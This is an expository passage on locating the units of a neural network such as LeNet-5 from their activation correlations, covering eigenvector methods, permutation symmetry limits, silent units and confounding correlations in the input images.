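Neuroscientists have used the same mathematics to look for cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez and colleagues counted each neuron's spikes (electrical pulses) in short time bins, correlated the counts, and kept the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceeded the Marchenko-Pastur threshold. Their 2011 paper, *Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis*, built on earlier methods by Nicolelis, Peyrache and others.

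In simulations, the number of eigenvalues above the threshold matched the number of assemblies if the assemblies were active enough. With 40 neurons that averaged one spike per bin, assembly members had to fire at least five spikes per bin when their assembly was active. With weaker activity, the method counted too few assemblies. The threshold was also reliable only with more time bins than neurons.

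To find out which neurons belong to which assembly, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues plotted each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its entries in the retained eigenvectors. Neurons outside every assembly lie near the origin. Members of the same assembly lie in roughly the same direction from the origin, at right angles to members of other assemblies.

When assemblies share neurons, an eigenvector may not correspond to a single assembly. This happened in a simulation with three assemblies, where one neuron belonged to all three and another to two. Grouping the neurons by their coordinates still recovered every assembly correctly. A localisation method may similarly do better by using several eigenvectors together than by interpreting each one separately, because there is no reason to expect each eigenvector to match exactly one layer or channel.

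The researchers also analysed recordings from rats. They detected three assemblies among 56 neurons in the hippocampus and the touch-sensing cortex, recorded while a rat explored a new object. Two of the assemblies included neurons from both regions. In a recording of 51 neurons during sleep, one of four assemblies spanned three regions. Nobody knows the true assemblies in a rat, so only the simulations test the method's accuracy. But if the results are right, neurons that are far apart in the brain can have similar eigenvector coordinates.

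The rat recording was also much better sampled than a typical record of LeNet would be. It contained about 3,900 time bins for 56 neurons, or 70 per neuron. Matching that ratio for LeNet-5 would require over 560,000 images.

### The layout of shuffled pixels

A closer parallel to localisation is recovering an image's layout after its pixels have been shuffled. Le Roux, Bengio and colleagues did this in *Learning the 2-D Topology of Images*, using 27×27-pixel pictures of objects on cluttered backgrounds. They shuffled every picture the same way and recovered the layout using only the correlations between pixels.

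Their method first converts each correlation ρ into a distance, √(−log |ρ|). It uses the absolute value because a strong negative correlation also suggests that two pixels are close, for instance on opposite sides of an edge. It then applies Isomap, which links each pixel to its four nearest neighbours, measures the distance between any two pixels along the shortest chain of links, and converts these path lengths into a matrix. The matrix's two leading eigenvectors, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, give the pixels' coordinates.

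The chains matter because correlation tracks true distance only over short ranges. Le Roux and colleagues compared four methods. Isomap gave the best layout, and using the converted correlations directly, without chains, gave the worst.

| Images | 10 | 50 | 100 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical error, in pixels | 9.25 | 2.43 | 1.68 | 1.21 | 1.13 |

They measured these errors after rotating, reflecting and rescaling each layout to best fit the original, because the method cannot determine a layout's orientation. A picture is recognisable with an average error of about one pixel, but localisation requires assigning every pixel to its exact place.

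Handwritten digits caused an additional problem because pixels near the border are almost always blank. Their tiny variations pulled them together and folded the layout over on itself, so the researchers dropped every pixel whose standard deviation was under 15 per cent of the largest. Silent units would need similar treatment, but a localisation method would still have to assign positions to the units it dropped.

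Rahman and Nemenman (2023), in *Inferring Local Structure from Pairwise Correlations*, used much less data per pixel. They shuffled the 2,500 pixels of artificial images made of overlapping discs, then applied t-SNE, a method that places strongly correlated pixels close together and gives less weight to distant pairs. With only 157 images, distances in the recovered layout had a correlation above 0.9 with the true distances. A layout learned from 40,000 artificial images also unscrambled photographs of landscapes, faces and animals.

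With 157 images, noise dominates most of the correlations. Rahman and Nemenman attribute their success to the few strong correlations between nearby pixels, which can be estimated well even from a small sample. They also found that the number of eigenvalues above the Marchenko-Pastur threshold was a good choice for the number of neighbours t-SNE should consider. The threshold is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems, at least for methods that build a map from reliable correlations between neighbours.

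Pixels have no wiring, so all the information in these experiments came from the images. Correlations due to images can therefore help place units within a feature map, even though they mislead a solver who treats them as evidence of connections. LeNet is a harder case because its units don't form a single sheet. C1 alone has six maps that cover the same picture, and a method that only places similar units close together could give units in different maps the same coordinates.

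### Using only the order of the correlations

Nonlinear functions change the sizes of the correlations, and the eigenvectors depend on those sizes. In the line of five, applying ReLU would reduce the neighbour correlation from 0.50 to 0.43 and leave the zero correlations at zero. The eigenvalues would change but the eigenvectors would not, because there is only one nonzero correlation value. With several different nonzero values, ReLU shrinks some proportionally more than others, so the eigenvectors generally change too.

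Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, avoid this problem by using only the order of the correlations, from strongest to weakest. ReLU preserves that order as long as the units have the same bias. In one of their examples, applying an increasing function to the entries of a matrix with four non-zero eigenvalues produced a matrix with many more.

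Their method starts with unconnected points, one per neuron, and links pairs in order of correlation, strongest first. At each stage it fills in every clique, a group of points that are all linked to one another, and counts the holes that remain. Linking neighbours leaves one hole in the ring of eight and none in the line of five. Correlations that fall with distance in some space leave far fewer holes than random ones, because two points close to a third are probably close to each other, so cliques form early and holes fill quickly.

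Giusti and colleagues tested this on place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular spot. In rats exploring a square box, the hole counts were consistent with a spatial arrangement in eight of nine recordings. In the recording they examined most closely, which had 88 neurons, the counts were about a tenth of those for shuffled correlations. The same pattern appeared in all five recordings of rats running on a wheel and in three of four during dreaming sleep. The researchers conclude that the arrangement reflects the hippocampal circuit and not merely the animal's changing location.

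Another simulation used neurons that responded to the rat's location but whose preferred areas were scrambled into scattered fragments. The hole counts no longer fitted a spatial arrangement, although they were still lower than for random correlations. A signal that drives all the neurons is therefore not enough to produce the spatial pattern.

Clique topology can thus detect that units have a spatial arrangement, but it doesn't provide their coordinates. *Clique topology of real symmetric matrices*, a supplement by Curto, Giusti and Itskov (2015), compares it to a matrix's eigenvalues, which also describe the matrix as a whole. Even the number of dimensions was hard to estimate from noisy recordings, and Giusti and colleagues describe the computation as practical for about 100 neurons, far fewer than LeNet's 8,094 units. A simpler way to locate units from the order of the correlations would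 be to replace each correlation with its rank and then compute eigenvectors. The resulting coordinates would stay the same if any increasing function were applied to all the correlations.

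## Which positions correlations cannot determine

Two trained networks can differ only in how their units are numbered. The solver can't determine the numbering from records of the units' activity, so some positions remain unknown no matter how many images the solver has.

Two units are exchangeable if they can trade places, keeping their weights, without changing what the next layer computes. For example, if units A and B in a fully connected hidden layer have activations *a* and *b*, a unit in the next layer might compute 5*a* − 4*b*. After A and B trade places, it computes −4*b* + 5*a*, which is the same number.

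The same holds for a whole layer. Write *W*<sub>1</sub> for its incoming weights, *W*<sub>2</sub> for its outgoing weights and σ for the function each unit applies. If a matrix *P* reorders the units, its transpose restores the order, and

$$(W_2P^{\top})\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^{\top}P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x).$$

The first step works because σ acts on each unit separately, so we can reorder the units before or after applying it. Biases move with their units. A layer of *n* units has *n*! orderings, and *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) notes that the counts for different hidden layers multiply. LeNet's F6 layer alone has 84 units and therefore 84! orderings, a number with 127 digits.

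### The 1/*n* limit

A solver cannot recover the order of units from correlations if the possible orderings are equivalent, random starting weights favour no order, and training doesn't introduce one. Equivalence alone is not enough. If training always put the most active unit first, for example, a solver could learn that pattern from other networks.

Tsuchida, Roosta and Gallagher (2018), in *Exchangeability and Kernel Invariance in Trained MLPs*, proved two properties of ordinary fully connected networks. First, if a layer's starting weights are independent draws from one distribution, every ordering of them is equally likely. Second, each training step makes the same changes to a reordered copy of a network as to the original, in the new order, so the two remain reordered copies of each other throughout training. The proof covers stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method,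 and its common variants Adam and RMSprop. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2023) extends the argument to convolutional networks.

Suppose a solver guesses that a certain row of the shuffled table is unit 12 in a layer of *n* units. For every training run in which the guess is right, there are *n* − 1 equally likely runs that produce the same table, one for each of the other numbers the unit could have. The guess is therefore right with probability 1/*n*, and an assignment of the whole layer gets one unit right on average, whatever the layer's size.

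This limit also applies to a solver given the full table of activations, or even the shuffled weights, because the argument does not depend on using correlations.

In *Task-dependent clustering in permutation-aligned neural network weights*, Krauss, Schilling and colleagues (2026) trained ten networks with 64 hidden units on each of three image datasets. Between networks trained on the same dataset, hidden units with the same number had an average correlation of only 0.07. This is rough evidence that a unit's number had almost no relation to what it did in these networks.

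### Where the premises fail

The first premise fails if the wiring distinguishes the units. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) describes networks in which the designer fixes some weights at zero so that each unit in a layer is missing a different set of inputs. The paper proves that no reordering of the hidden units preserves such an architecture. A solver would still have to detect the missing inputs from the correlations, but symmetry would no longer rule out recovering a unit's position.

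Shortcut connections help less in determining a unit's position. In a residual network, the activation of each unit in one layer also goes directly to a particular unit in a later layer. *Graph Metanetworks for Processing Diverse Neural Architectures* (Lim, Maron and colleagues, 2023) shows that this ties the orderings of different layers together. If two layers of *n* units must share one ordering, there are *n*! possibilities instead of (*n*!)², but the chance of correctly identifying any one unit is still 1/*n*.

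The second premise fails if networks start from the same weights. Two networks fine-tuned from the same base model may keep corresponding units under the same numbers, so a solver that had learned from one could give the numbers of units in the other. The premise also fails for the F6 layer of the original LeNet-5. LeCun and colleagues set the output units' templates by hand as small pictures of the characters, with one F6 unit for each of the 84 pixels. Each F6 unit's number therefore had a meaning before training, although units whose pixel was the same in all ten pictures remained exchangeable.

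The third premise would fail for a training rule that, unlike standard training, treated units differently according to their number, for example by penalising large weights more heavily in higher-numbered units.

The labels fix each output unit's role, so output units are not interchangeable. The unit for the digit 3 has to respond to threes in every network. *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation* (Piven, Eitan and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats hidden units in a layer as interchangeable but gives each input and output its own identity. A localisation solver receives neither images nor labels, so it would have to identify the outputs indirectly. If networks often confuse fours with nines, for example, those two outputs may have a characteristic correlation that a solver can learn from other networks.

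### Channels, rows and columns

Swapping two channels in a convolutional layer, together with their filters and the next layer's weights for them, doesn't change the network's output. Swapping two rows or columns does change it, because each unit would get the wrong window. Reordering the weights inside a filter doesn't correct this, because, as *Interfaces and Modules* points out, it produces a different convolution.

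The table gives the best possible score on a newly trained network. It uses the textbook LeNet, with its full C3 wiring, and assumes that a solver identifies every unit's layer, row and column without error.

| Layer | Units | Exchangeable alternatives, including the true position | Best average number exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 4,704 | 6 | 784 |
| S2 | 1,176 | 6 | 196 |
| C3 | 1,600 | 16 | 100 |
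| S4 | 400 | 16 | 25 |
| C5 | 120 | 120 | 1 |
| F6 | 84 | 84 | 1 |
| Output | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 8,094 | | 1,117 |

Even this ideal solver would average only 13.8 per cent, but its only mistakes would be in assigning arbitrary names. It could group the 784 units of each C1 map correctly and match each map to the right S2 map. This leaves 6! × 16! × 120! × 84! equally good complete assignments, a number with 342 digits. The number of possible orderings at the outset had more than 28,000 digits, so correlations could in principle settle most of the problem.

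The sparser wiring of the original LeNet-5 reduces the ambiguity. LeCun and colleagues in effect arranged the six S2 maps in a ring, and each C3 map takes input from three neighbouring S2 maps, four neighbours, two opposite pairs of neighbours, or all six. Only the 12 rotations and reflections of the ring preserve this scheme, compared with 720 possible reorderings under full wiring. An S2 map can still be anywhere on the ring, so the chance of identifying its position stays at one in six. In C3, however, the map with all six inputs has a unique position, and the best achievable average rises from one correctly identified map out of 16 to four.

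### Left and right

Rows and columns can also be ambiguous if the images have symmetries of their own.

Reversing every filter in a trained convolutional network from left to right, along with the weights from the last feature maps to the dense layers, gives a second network. When this network is given the mirror image of a picture, it produces the mirror image of every original feature map. If an image set includes the mirror image of every picture, the two networks therefore have the same correlations over it, except that the columns of each feature map are in reverse order. If the training set is also mirror-symmetric, both networks are equally likely to arise, so a solver with no earlier information about the network can't determine which of the two it has.

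The small filters from earlier show how this happens. With white-noise inputs, a unit with the filter 1, 1, 1 has a correlation of 0.41 with a −1, 0, 1 unit one place to its left. If the second filter is reversed to 1, 0, −1, the unit with that correlation is one place to the right instead. A solver can detect that the peak is off to one side, but it can't determine which side without information about which of the two filters the network learned.

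The solver chooses left and right only once for the whole network. If that choice is correct, every column can be right; otherwise, every unit outside a central column is on the wrong side. No choice of features removes this ambiguity because, unlike the arbitrary sign of an eigenvector, it doesn't come from the software.

Mirror-symmetric training is common. For example, Piven and colleagues randomly flipped the training images horizontally when they trained 50,000 small classifiers of colour photographs. In those networks, only an asymmetry in the recorded images could distinguish left from right, for instance if they tended to be brighter on one side. LeNet is usually trained on images of handwritten digits. Because a mirrored 3 is not a 3, LeNet's filters may carry some evidence of direction even if the recorded images don't.

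Units away from the borders of a feature map can all have the same pattern of correlations. Units near a border differ because they have fewer neighbours or receive blank padding in place of image. This breaks the translation symmetry, so a solver can locate units by counting inwards from the edge. Equal padding on both sides leaves the mirror symmetry intact, so it does not help the solver tell left from right. Padding that wraps around, so that the last column borders the first, keeps both symmetries.

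Stride, the number of places a window moves at each step, can break the mirror symmetry. Suppose a three-pixel window moves two places at a time across a row of eight pixels with one blank pixel at each end. Its four positions cover the left blank and pixels 1–2, then pixels 2–4, 4–6 and 6–8, but never the right blank. Only the leftmost unit has a blank input, which the solver can use to distinguish the two ends. In LeNet, every layer is mirror-symmetric because the 5×5 windows move one place at a time and the 2×2 pooling blocks fit the maps exactly.

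### What a perfect assignment can mean

These limits apply to recovering positions in a new network. Testing on the network that supplied the training examples is easier, and a perfect score there does not mean the same thing as a perfect score on a new network.

Suppose the solver knows the true positions of half a network's units and must place the rest. In a convolutional layer, it can use the known units to tell which map is number 3 and which side is left. It can then assign each remaining unit to the map whose members it resembles, and use the unit's neighbours to find its row and column. A perfect assignment of these layers, including channel numbers, is therefore possible. In a dense layer, the known units only rule out their own positions. If 42 of F6's 84 units are known, the other 42 are still exchangeable, and the solver will place one of them correctly on average.

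A solver could instead learn the positions of all the units from one image set and then place the same units using a second set. Even dense units can be identified exactly in this test, because each unit is the same both times and may keep a recognisable pattern of correlations. Success would show that the patterns are stable across images, but not that the solver had learned a rule that works on other networks.

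On a network with fresh random weights, a solver's assignment can be perfect only up to symmetry. A fair test would check whether a single renumbering of the channels and hidden units, with a single reflection if necessary, makes the whole assignment correct. The same renumbering must apply everywhere, because otherwise a solver could scatter the units of one map across all six channels without penalty.

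If the supervised method's perfect assignment on LeNet includes exact channel numbers and exact places in the dense layers, the method must have had information about that particular network or about networks with the same starting weights.

### Dense units with local fields

So far the architecture has determined which units look at which part of the image. Training can produce the same arrangement without it.

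In *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks*, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) trained a network with one dense hidden layer of 100 units on 28×28 images. They generated each image from random values that varied smoothly across the grid, then sharpened it to create edges. The network learned to distinguish finer patterns from coarser ones with over 98 per cent accuracy.

After training, about half the hidden units had large weights only in a small patch of the image. Each unit's receptive field, as the term is used here, was still the whole image, since every pixel could affect the unit. The other half had weights that oscillated across the image. To measure the difference, Ingrosso and Goldt divided the sum of the fourth powers of a unit's weights by the square of the sum of their squares. This ratio is 1 if all the weight is on one pixel and 1/784 if it is spread evenly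 over the image. During training, it rose sharply for the local units and stayed very small for the others.

In larger layers, the patches together covered the whole input and closely resembled the filters of a convolutional network trained on the same task. One version had 301 hidden units and inputs arranged in a line. Training left the local units in no particular order, so they formed a diagonal band when plotted only after Ingrosso and Goldt sorted them by the centre of their patch.

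In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the images with Gaussian ones that had the same covariance between pixels but no sharp edges. The network was only slightly less accurate, but none of its units became local. The patches therefore came from edges and other features that pairwise correlations between pixels don't capture. The wiring can't have produced them, because a dense layer doesn't encode which pixels are adjacent. *On the non-universality of deep learning* (2022) shows that shuffling the inputs in the same way for every example only shuffles what such a network learns, provided its starting weights have no preferred order.

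Ingrosso and Goldt didn't report correlations between the hidden units' activations, but local units with overlapping patches should correlate much as neighbours in a convolutional map do. Eigenvectors should then arrange the units by the centres of their patches. The resulting map would accurately describe what the units respond to, but it would be a misleading guide to the architecture because the layer has no rows or columns. A classifier trained on LeNet could easily misclassify these units as part of C1.

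I think the most serious objection to reading architecture from correlations is that a connection with a weight of zero and a missing connection have exactly the same effect in the linear formula *WSW*<sup>⊤</sup>. Correlations reflect the connections a network uses on a given set of images, and the architecture only limits what those can be. Knowing the architecture partly protects a LeNet solver, because the architecture specifies that exactly 4,704 units belong to C1 and that F6 has no grid to fill. It is less clear how often dense layers in ordinary classifiers develop local fields. Ingrosso and Goldt used images designed to have the same statistics everywhere, and even then half the units didn't become local.

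### Matching units with more information

A second network can serve as a reference. When Li and colleagues matched channels between AlexNet-style networks by correlation, the quality of the matches varied greatly. In the first layer, the best-matched channels had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Matches were closest in the first and fifth convolutional layers and poorest in the fourth. One suggested explanation is that two networks may split the same features across channels differently. If one uses six channels to represent faces and the other uses five, a one-to-one matching has to pair the sixth with an unrelated channel.

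Krauss and colleagues instead matched hidden units by their weights, then checked the matches on 3,000 images. They compared their method with Git Re-Basin, an established method that searches for the pairing of units whose weights are most similar overall.

| Average correlation of paired units | Original numbering | Their method | Git Re-Basin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks trained on the same dataset | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
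| Networks trained on different datasets | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 |

Both methods found real similarities between networks trained on the same data, but they agreed on the partner of only 16.5 per cent of units on average. Many units evidently have no single obvious counterpart. Even a good match does not overcome the 1/*n* limit. It can show that unit 40 in one network has the same function as unit 12 in another, but both numbers are arbitrary results of the starting weights.

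A unit's exact position is easy to recover by comparing weights with an unshuffled copy of the same network. In *Find the Lady*, De Sousa Trias, Mitrea and colleagues tested whether this still works after the weights change. They restored every unit to its position in nine unaltered networks, and did the same for an image classifier after slight further training. When they added random noise as large as the natural spread of the weights, they still recovered every position in eight of the nine networks and 76 per cent of positions in the ninth.

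In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2024) tried to recover a network's weights from only its inputs and numerical outputs, without a reference or a record of internal activity. Their method trains several "student" networks to imitate the target, typically with four times as many hidden units as the target. It then groups units from all the students by the similarity of their incoming weights. Units that copy the target's units recur in most students, while superfluous units differ between students, so the method keeps the large, consistent groups and merges each into one unit. Deeper networks need a new round of students for each layer.

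With fourfold expansion, the method correctly identified 118 of 150 small artificial targets. For seven types of unit in networks trained on handwritten digits, it recovered the hidden weights closely but returned 1 to 12 per cent too many units. For one network trained on colour photographs, it returned nearly twice as many units as it should have. The method requires so much computation that it has so far been limited to small networks.

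Even a complete success leaves the order of the hidden units unknown, which confirms that the 1/*n* limit isn't a weakness of correlations. Martinelli and colleagues also list ambiguities in the weights, only some of which affect correlations. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights preserves the network's output. It also preserves the unit's correlations, because Pearson correlation ignores scale. For tanh, an S-shaped function symmetric about zero, reversing the signs of a unit's bias and all its weights also preserves the output, but it flips the sign of every correlation the unit has with the others. If positive and negative starting weights are equally likely, the two versions of the unit are too. A method for tanh networks should therefore not rely on the sign of the correlation between units in different channels.

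## Supervised localisation in LeNet: method, results and failures

In *Inferring the location of neurons within an artificial network from their activity*, Dyer and Griffin (2023) tested whether a program can learn to locate LeNet's units from their activation correlations. They used supervised learning, training the program on examples with known answers, with features derived from the eigenvectors of the correlation matrix as inputs. No single image set led to a perfect assignment, but combining the features from several sets did. They also found that an image set works well if it activates the whole network and contains few confounding correlations.

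They argue that artificial networks are useful for developing inference methods because an experimenter can control them, and they propose a series of such tasks, starting with the LeNet task. Inferences from animal recordings are rarely as easy to check. In *Learning neural connectivity from firing activity*, researchers inferred connections from 442 recording sessions in the rat hippocampus, each with 64 to 256 neurons. Nobody knows the true connections between those neurons, so the researchers could only check whether their results were biologically plausible.

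### From recorded activity to an assignment

Each training example pairs a unit's eigenvector features with its known position. The simplest design treats every position as a separate category, but then each trained LeNet provides only one example per category. Predicting the layer, channel, row and column separately makes better use of the data. In C1, for example, each network provides 168 examples of every row number, 28 from each of the six maps.

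The program outputs a score for each pairing of a unit with a position. Suppose it gives unit A a 0.9 chance of being at position 1 and a 0.1 chance of being at position 2, and gives unit B chances of 0.6 and 0.4. Assigning each unit to its most likely position would put both at position 1. A one-to-one assignment instead uses the arrangement with the highest combined score. Putting A at position 1 and B at position 2 scores 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while the reverse scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so B goes to position 2 even though its score for position 1 is higher.

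Standard algorithms can find the best one-to-one assignment without trying every ordering. Their running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of units. For LeNet-5 that means about 530 billion steps, which is manageable on an ordinary computer.

When Li and colleagues matched channels between networks, these two ways of pairing gave the same match for most channels. Where they differed, the one-to-one pairing was often much worse, because some channels had no real counterpart in the other network. Localisation avoids that problem because every position in the architecture holds exactly one unit.

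However, the one-to-one rule makes errors spread. A misplaced unit occupies another unit's position, so an assignment can't contain exactly one mistake. One wrong placement can shift a whole row of similar units by one position.

A perfect assignment is also a strict standard for a network with 8,094 units. If a program placed each unit correctly 99.9 per cent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get the whole network right about three times in 10,000. At 99.99 per cent, it would succeed 45 per cent of the time. When an image set fails to give a perfect assignment, the program may therefore have misplaced anywhere from two units to thousands.

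Where the numbering of channels or units is arbitrary, the 1/*n* limit also means no method can reliably get a perfect score on a network trained from fresh random weights.

### Silent units

A silent unit's activation never changes, so its correlations are undefined. Most software returns an error code instead of a number, and a single such entry prevents it from calculating eigenvectors for the whole network.

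A solver can set the silent units' undefined correlations to zero. Each silent unit then has its own eigenvector, with an eigenvalue of 1, and an entry of zero in all the leading eigenvectors, so every silent unit gets the same features, whatever its layer. Adding a little random noise to the silent units' activations instead makes their correlations defined but meaningless.

The one-to-one rule helps if only one unit is silent, since that unit must belong in the one position left over. With more silent units, the solver has to guess, and on average it will place one of them correctly, however many there are.

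Many units in LeNet-5 can be silent when the inputs are handwritten digits. LeCun and colleagues scaled their digits to fit a 20×20 square, and the network's input is 32×32. If every digit stayed within the central 20×20 square, the six outermost pixels on each side would always be blank. The C1 units in the two outermost rows and columns on each side would then receive only blank pixels and be silent whatever their weights.

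| Layer | Units per map | Silent units per map | Silent units in the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 784 | 208 | 1,248 |
| S2 | 196 | 52 | 312 |
| C3 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Together these make 1,560 silent units, or 19 per cent of the network. A solver that placed all the remaining units correctly would average only 81 per cent. The real figure depends on how the digits are centred, because some strokes extend outside the square.

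Much of this loss comes from relying on correlations alone. All the silent units in a C1 map output the same constant, because they apply the same filter to the same blank patch. The silent units in each S2 map also share a constant. Unless two of these constants were equal, a solver with the full table of activations could sort the silent units into six groups of 208 and six groups of 52, and the group sizes would show which layer each unit belongs to. Pearson correlations lack this information because they do not depend on each unit's average level.

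Nearly silent units cause a different problem, because their correlations depend on one or two images and carry almost no information about the wiring. If two units are active on the same single image and output zero on all the others, their correlation is exactly 1, even if they are unconnected and in different layers. Neighbouring units can have a correlation close to zero if each is active on a different single image. An image set therefore activates the network fully only if each unit varies across many images.

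A ReLU unit is silent if its weighted sum stays at or below zero for every image. An S-shaped function such as tanh never becomes completely flat in theory, but in the common 32-bit number format, tanh rounds to exactly 1 for any sum above about 9. A tanh unit whose sums always exceed that is therefore silent in the recording.

Changing the images can't help if a unit is silent for every possible input. In its explanation of a small trained classifier, *Solving the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges* counts 121 of the 200 units in one layer as dead, meaning useless. Useless units aren't necessarily silent, though. If a unit's activation varies without affecting the output, it still has correlations, so a solver might be able to place it.

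### Confounding correlations

Confounding correlations can make units appear to be in the wrong layer. This happens in the row of units that each sum three neighbouring inputs if every white-noise image is first blurred by replacing each pixel with the sum of itself and its two neighbours. Layer one performs the same calculation, so the blurred pixels have exactly the correlations that layer-one units had without the blur. Layer one then has the correlations that layer two had, and so on.

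| Correlation of neighbours | White-noise images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0 | 0.67 |
| Layer one | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Layer two | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Layer three | 0.89 | 0.92 |

A program trained on white noise and tested on blurred images would place layer-one units in layer two and layer-two units in layer three. Using more of the correlation matrix would not reveal the mistake, because correlations between units further apart, and between units in different layers, also exactly match those one layer deeper under white noise.

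Knowing the architecture can help here. If the network has three layers of equal size, the program's first guesses leave layer one empty and put two layers' worth of units in layer three. A one-to-one assignment has to fill layer one, and it puts all three layers in the right order if it minimises the sum of squared differences between the observed and expected neighbour correlations. But for one unit from each layer, that sum is 0.034 for the correct arrangement and 0.037 for the next best, so a little noise could reverse the result.

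This correction works because neighbour correlation rises steadily with depth in the example. In LeNet, pooling interrupts the rise. The next table is for a network with LeNet-5's window sizes, equal weights and no nonlinear functions. The images are blurred by summing each 5×5 block of pixels.

| Correlation of horizontal neighbours | White-noise images | Blurred images |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
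| S2 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| C3 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| S4 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

A program that had learned the white-noise values would now mistake C1 for C3, two layers deeper, and S2 for C1, one layer shallower. S4's new value is almost equally close to the white-noise values for S4 and C1. Ranking the layers by neighbour correlation doesn't fix this, because the blur raises C1 above C3 and S2 above S4. Real filters have unequal weights, so the numbers in a trained LeNet would differ, but its pooling layers could cause the same confusion.

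These mistakes happen when a program trains on one kind of image and is then used on another. If the training examples also come from blurred images, the program can learn that 0.84 indicates layer one. But blurring makes the layers harder to tell apart, because the gap between layers one and two in the simple row shrinks from 0.18 to 0.05. With 100 images, the gap is about three times the typical sampling error in layer one's neighbour correlation for white noise, but less than twice the corresponding error for blurred images. Recording more images would reduce the sampling error but would not change the gap.

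Differences in brightness between images produce another kind of confounding. Suppose each pixel is the sum of white noise with variance 1 and a brightness level with variance 1/3 that is the same for every pixel in an image but varies between images. A unit that sums three pixels then has a variance of 6, half of it from brightness. Any two such units correlate at 0.5 or more, however far apart they are.

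In a ring of 100 such units, the leading eigenvector accounts for more than half of the total variance, but its entries are all equal, so it contains no information about position. The eigenvectors that show where the units sit come after it. A solver can discard the leading eigenvector here, but doing so is riskier in a real network, where some filters may have weights that add up to zero, such as −1, 0, 1, and so don't respond to overall brightness. The leading eigenvector would then separate channels that respond to brightness from channels that don't, which could be useful.

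A solver can check an image set for silent units by counting the rows in the table whose values never change. Confounding is harder to detect without seeing the images, because shared inputs and the images themselves can produce equally high correlations.

### Why one image set may not be enough

Dyer and Griffin's two requirements can conflict. White noise has no correlations between pixels, so it avoids confounding, but it may barely activate units that respond to specific patterns.

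A ReLU unit might have 25 weights, each 0.2 or −0.2, and a bias of −4. If an image patch has pixel values of 1 and −1 whose signs match those of the weights, the weighted sum is 5 and the output is 1. For Gaussian white noise with the same variance, the weighted sum has a standard deviation of 1, so the sum exceeds 4 on only about one image in 32,000. The unit would have a 91 per cent chance of being silent on every one of 3,000 noise images.

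If a whole C1 map used this filter, about 71 of its 784 units would be active on at least one image, and 68 of those on only one. The map would be almost useless for localisation, even though nothing is wrong with the network and the images contain no confounding correlations.

Photographs or digits are more likely to contain the patterns that a trained network detects, but their pixels are correlated, and digits leave the borders blank. Increasing the contrast of the noise would activate more units without adding correlations between pixels. In the example, doubling the contrast would raise the proportion of images that activate the unit from one in 32,000 to about one in 44. However, deeper units may require combinations of features that noise rarely produces at any contrast. This conflict between activating units and keeping pixels uncorrelated could plausibly explain why no single set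 of images was enough in Dyer and Griffin's experiments.

### Joining features from several image sets

Two units can have identical activations on one image set and different activations on another. For example, four units might sit at the corners of a square. In image set A, brightness varies only from left to right, so the two units on each side always have the same activation, while a left unit and a right unit correlate at 0.5. In image set B, brightness varies only from top to bottom, so the two units in each row always have the same activation, while a top unit and a bottom unit correlate at 0.5.

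Under both sets, the leading eigenvector is the same for all four units. The second eigenvector separates left from right under set A and top from bottom under set B.

| Unit | Second eigenvector, set A | Second eigenvector, set B |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom right | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Neither column alone identifies a unit, but together they distinguish all four. To join features in this way, the solver computes the correlation matrix and its eigenvectors separately for each image set, then puts each unit's numbers from all the sets into one list. Twenty eigenvectors from each of three sets would give 60 features per unit. The solver needs a record of which columns of the activation table came from which set, but it still doesn't need the images.

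Combining the two sets would work less well here. If each set made up half of the images and the units had the same mean and variance under both, units at adjacent corners of the square would correlate at 0.75 and those at opposite corners at 0.5. The left-right and top-bottom eigenvectors would then have the same eigenvalue, so software could return any rotation of them. Keeping the sets separate distinguishes the two eigenvectors but doesn't determine their signs.

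Joining the features from digits and noise also helps with silent units, because a unit needs useful features from only one of the sets. Noise that fills the whole frame can activate border units that are silent for digits, and digits can activate selective units that are silent for noise.

A unit that is active for noise but silent for digits may sit near the border of a feature map. To use this clue, the solver has to record silence as a separate feature. If it only fills in the missing eigenvector entries with zeros, it can't reliably tell silent units from active ones, whose entries can also be zero.

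Confounding correlations are also easier to handle if they differ between sets. In the table of LeNet layers, C3 under white noise and C1 under blurred images have similar neighbour correlations, 0.91 and 0.94. A program given both sets can compare two values for each layer. From white noise to blurred images, the correlation rises from 0.80 to 0.94 in C1 but only from 0.91 to 0.93 in C3. This change can identify a layer even if the correlation under one set does not. If both sets contain the same confounding correlations, joining the sets adds much less.

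Using several sets usually means using more images, which improves the results even if the images are no more varied. For LeNet-5, going from 3,000 images to 9,000 lowers the Marchenko-Pastur threshold from 7.0 to 3.8, so more eigenvectors can be distinguished from chance. To show that variety itself matters, an experimenter would need to compare three sets of 3,000 images with one set of 9,000.

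Trying many combinations also makes it easier to find one that works by chance. Ten image sets can form 1,023 combinations. If an experimenter picks the combination that scores best on one network, its score on a second network is better evidence that it works in general than its score on the first.

### Larger networks, missing units and noise

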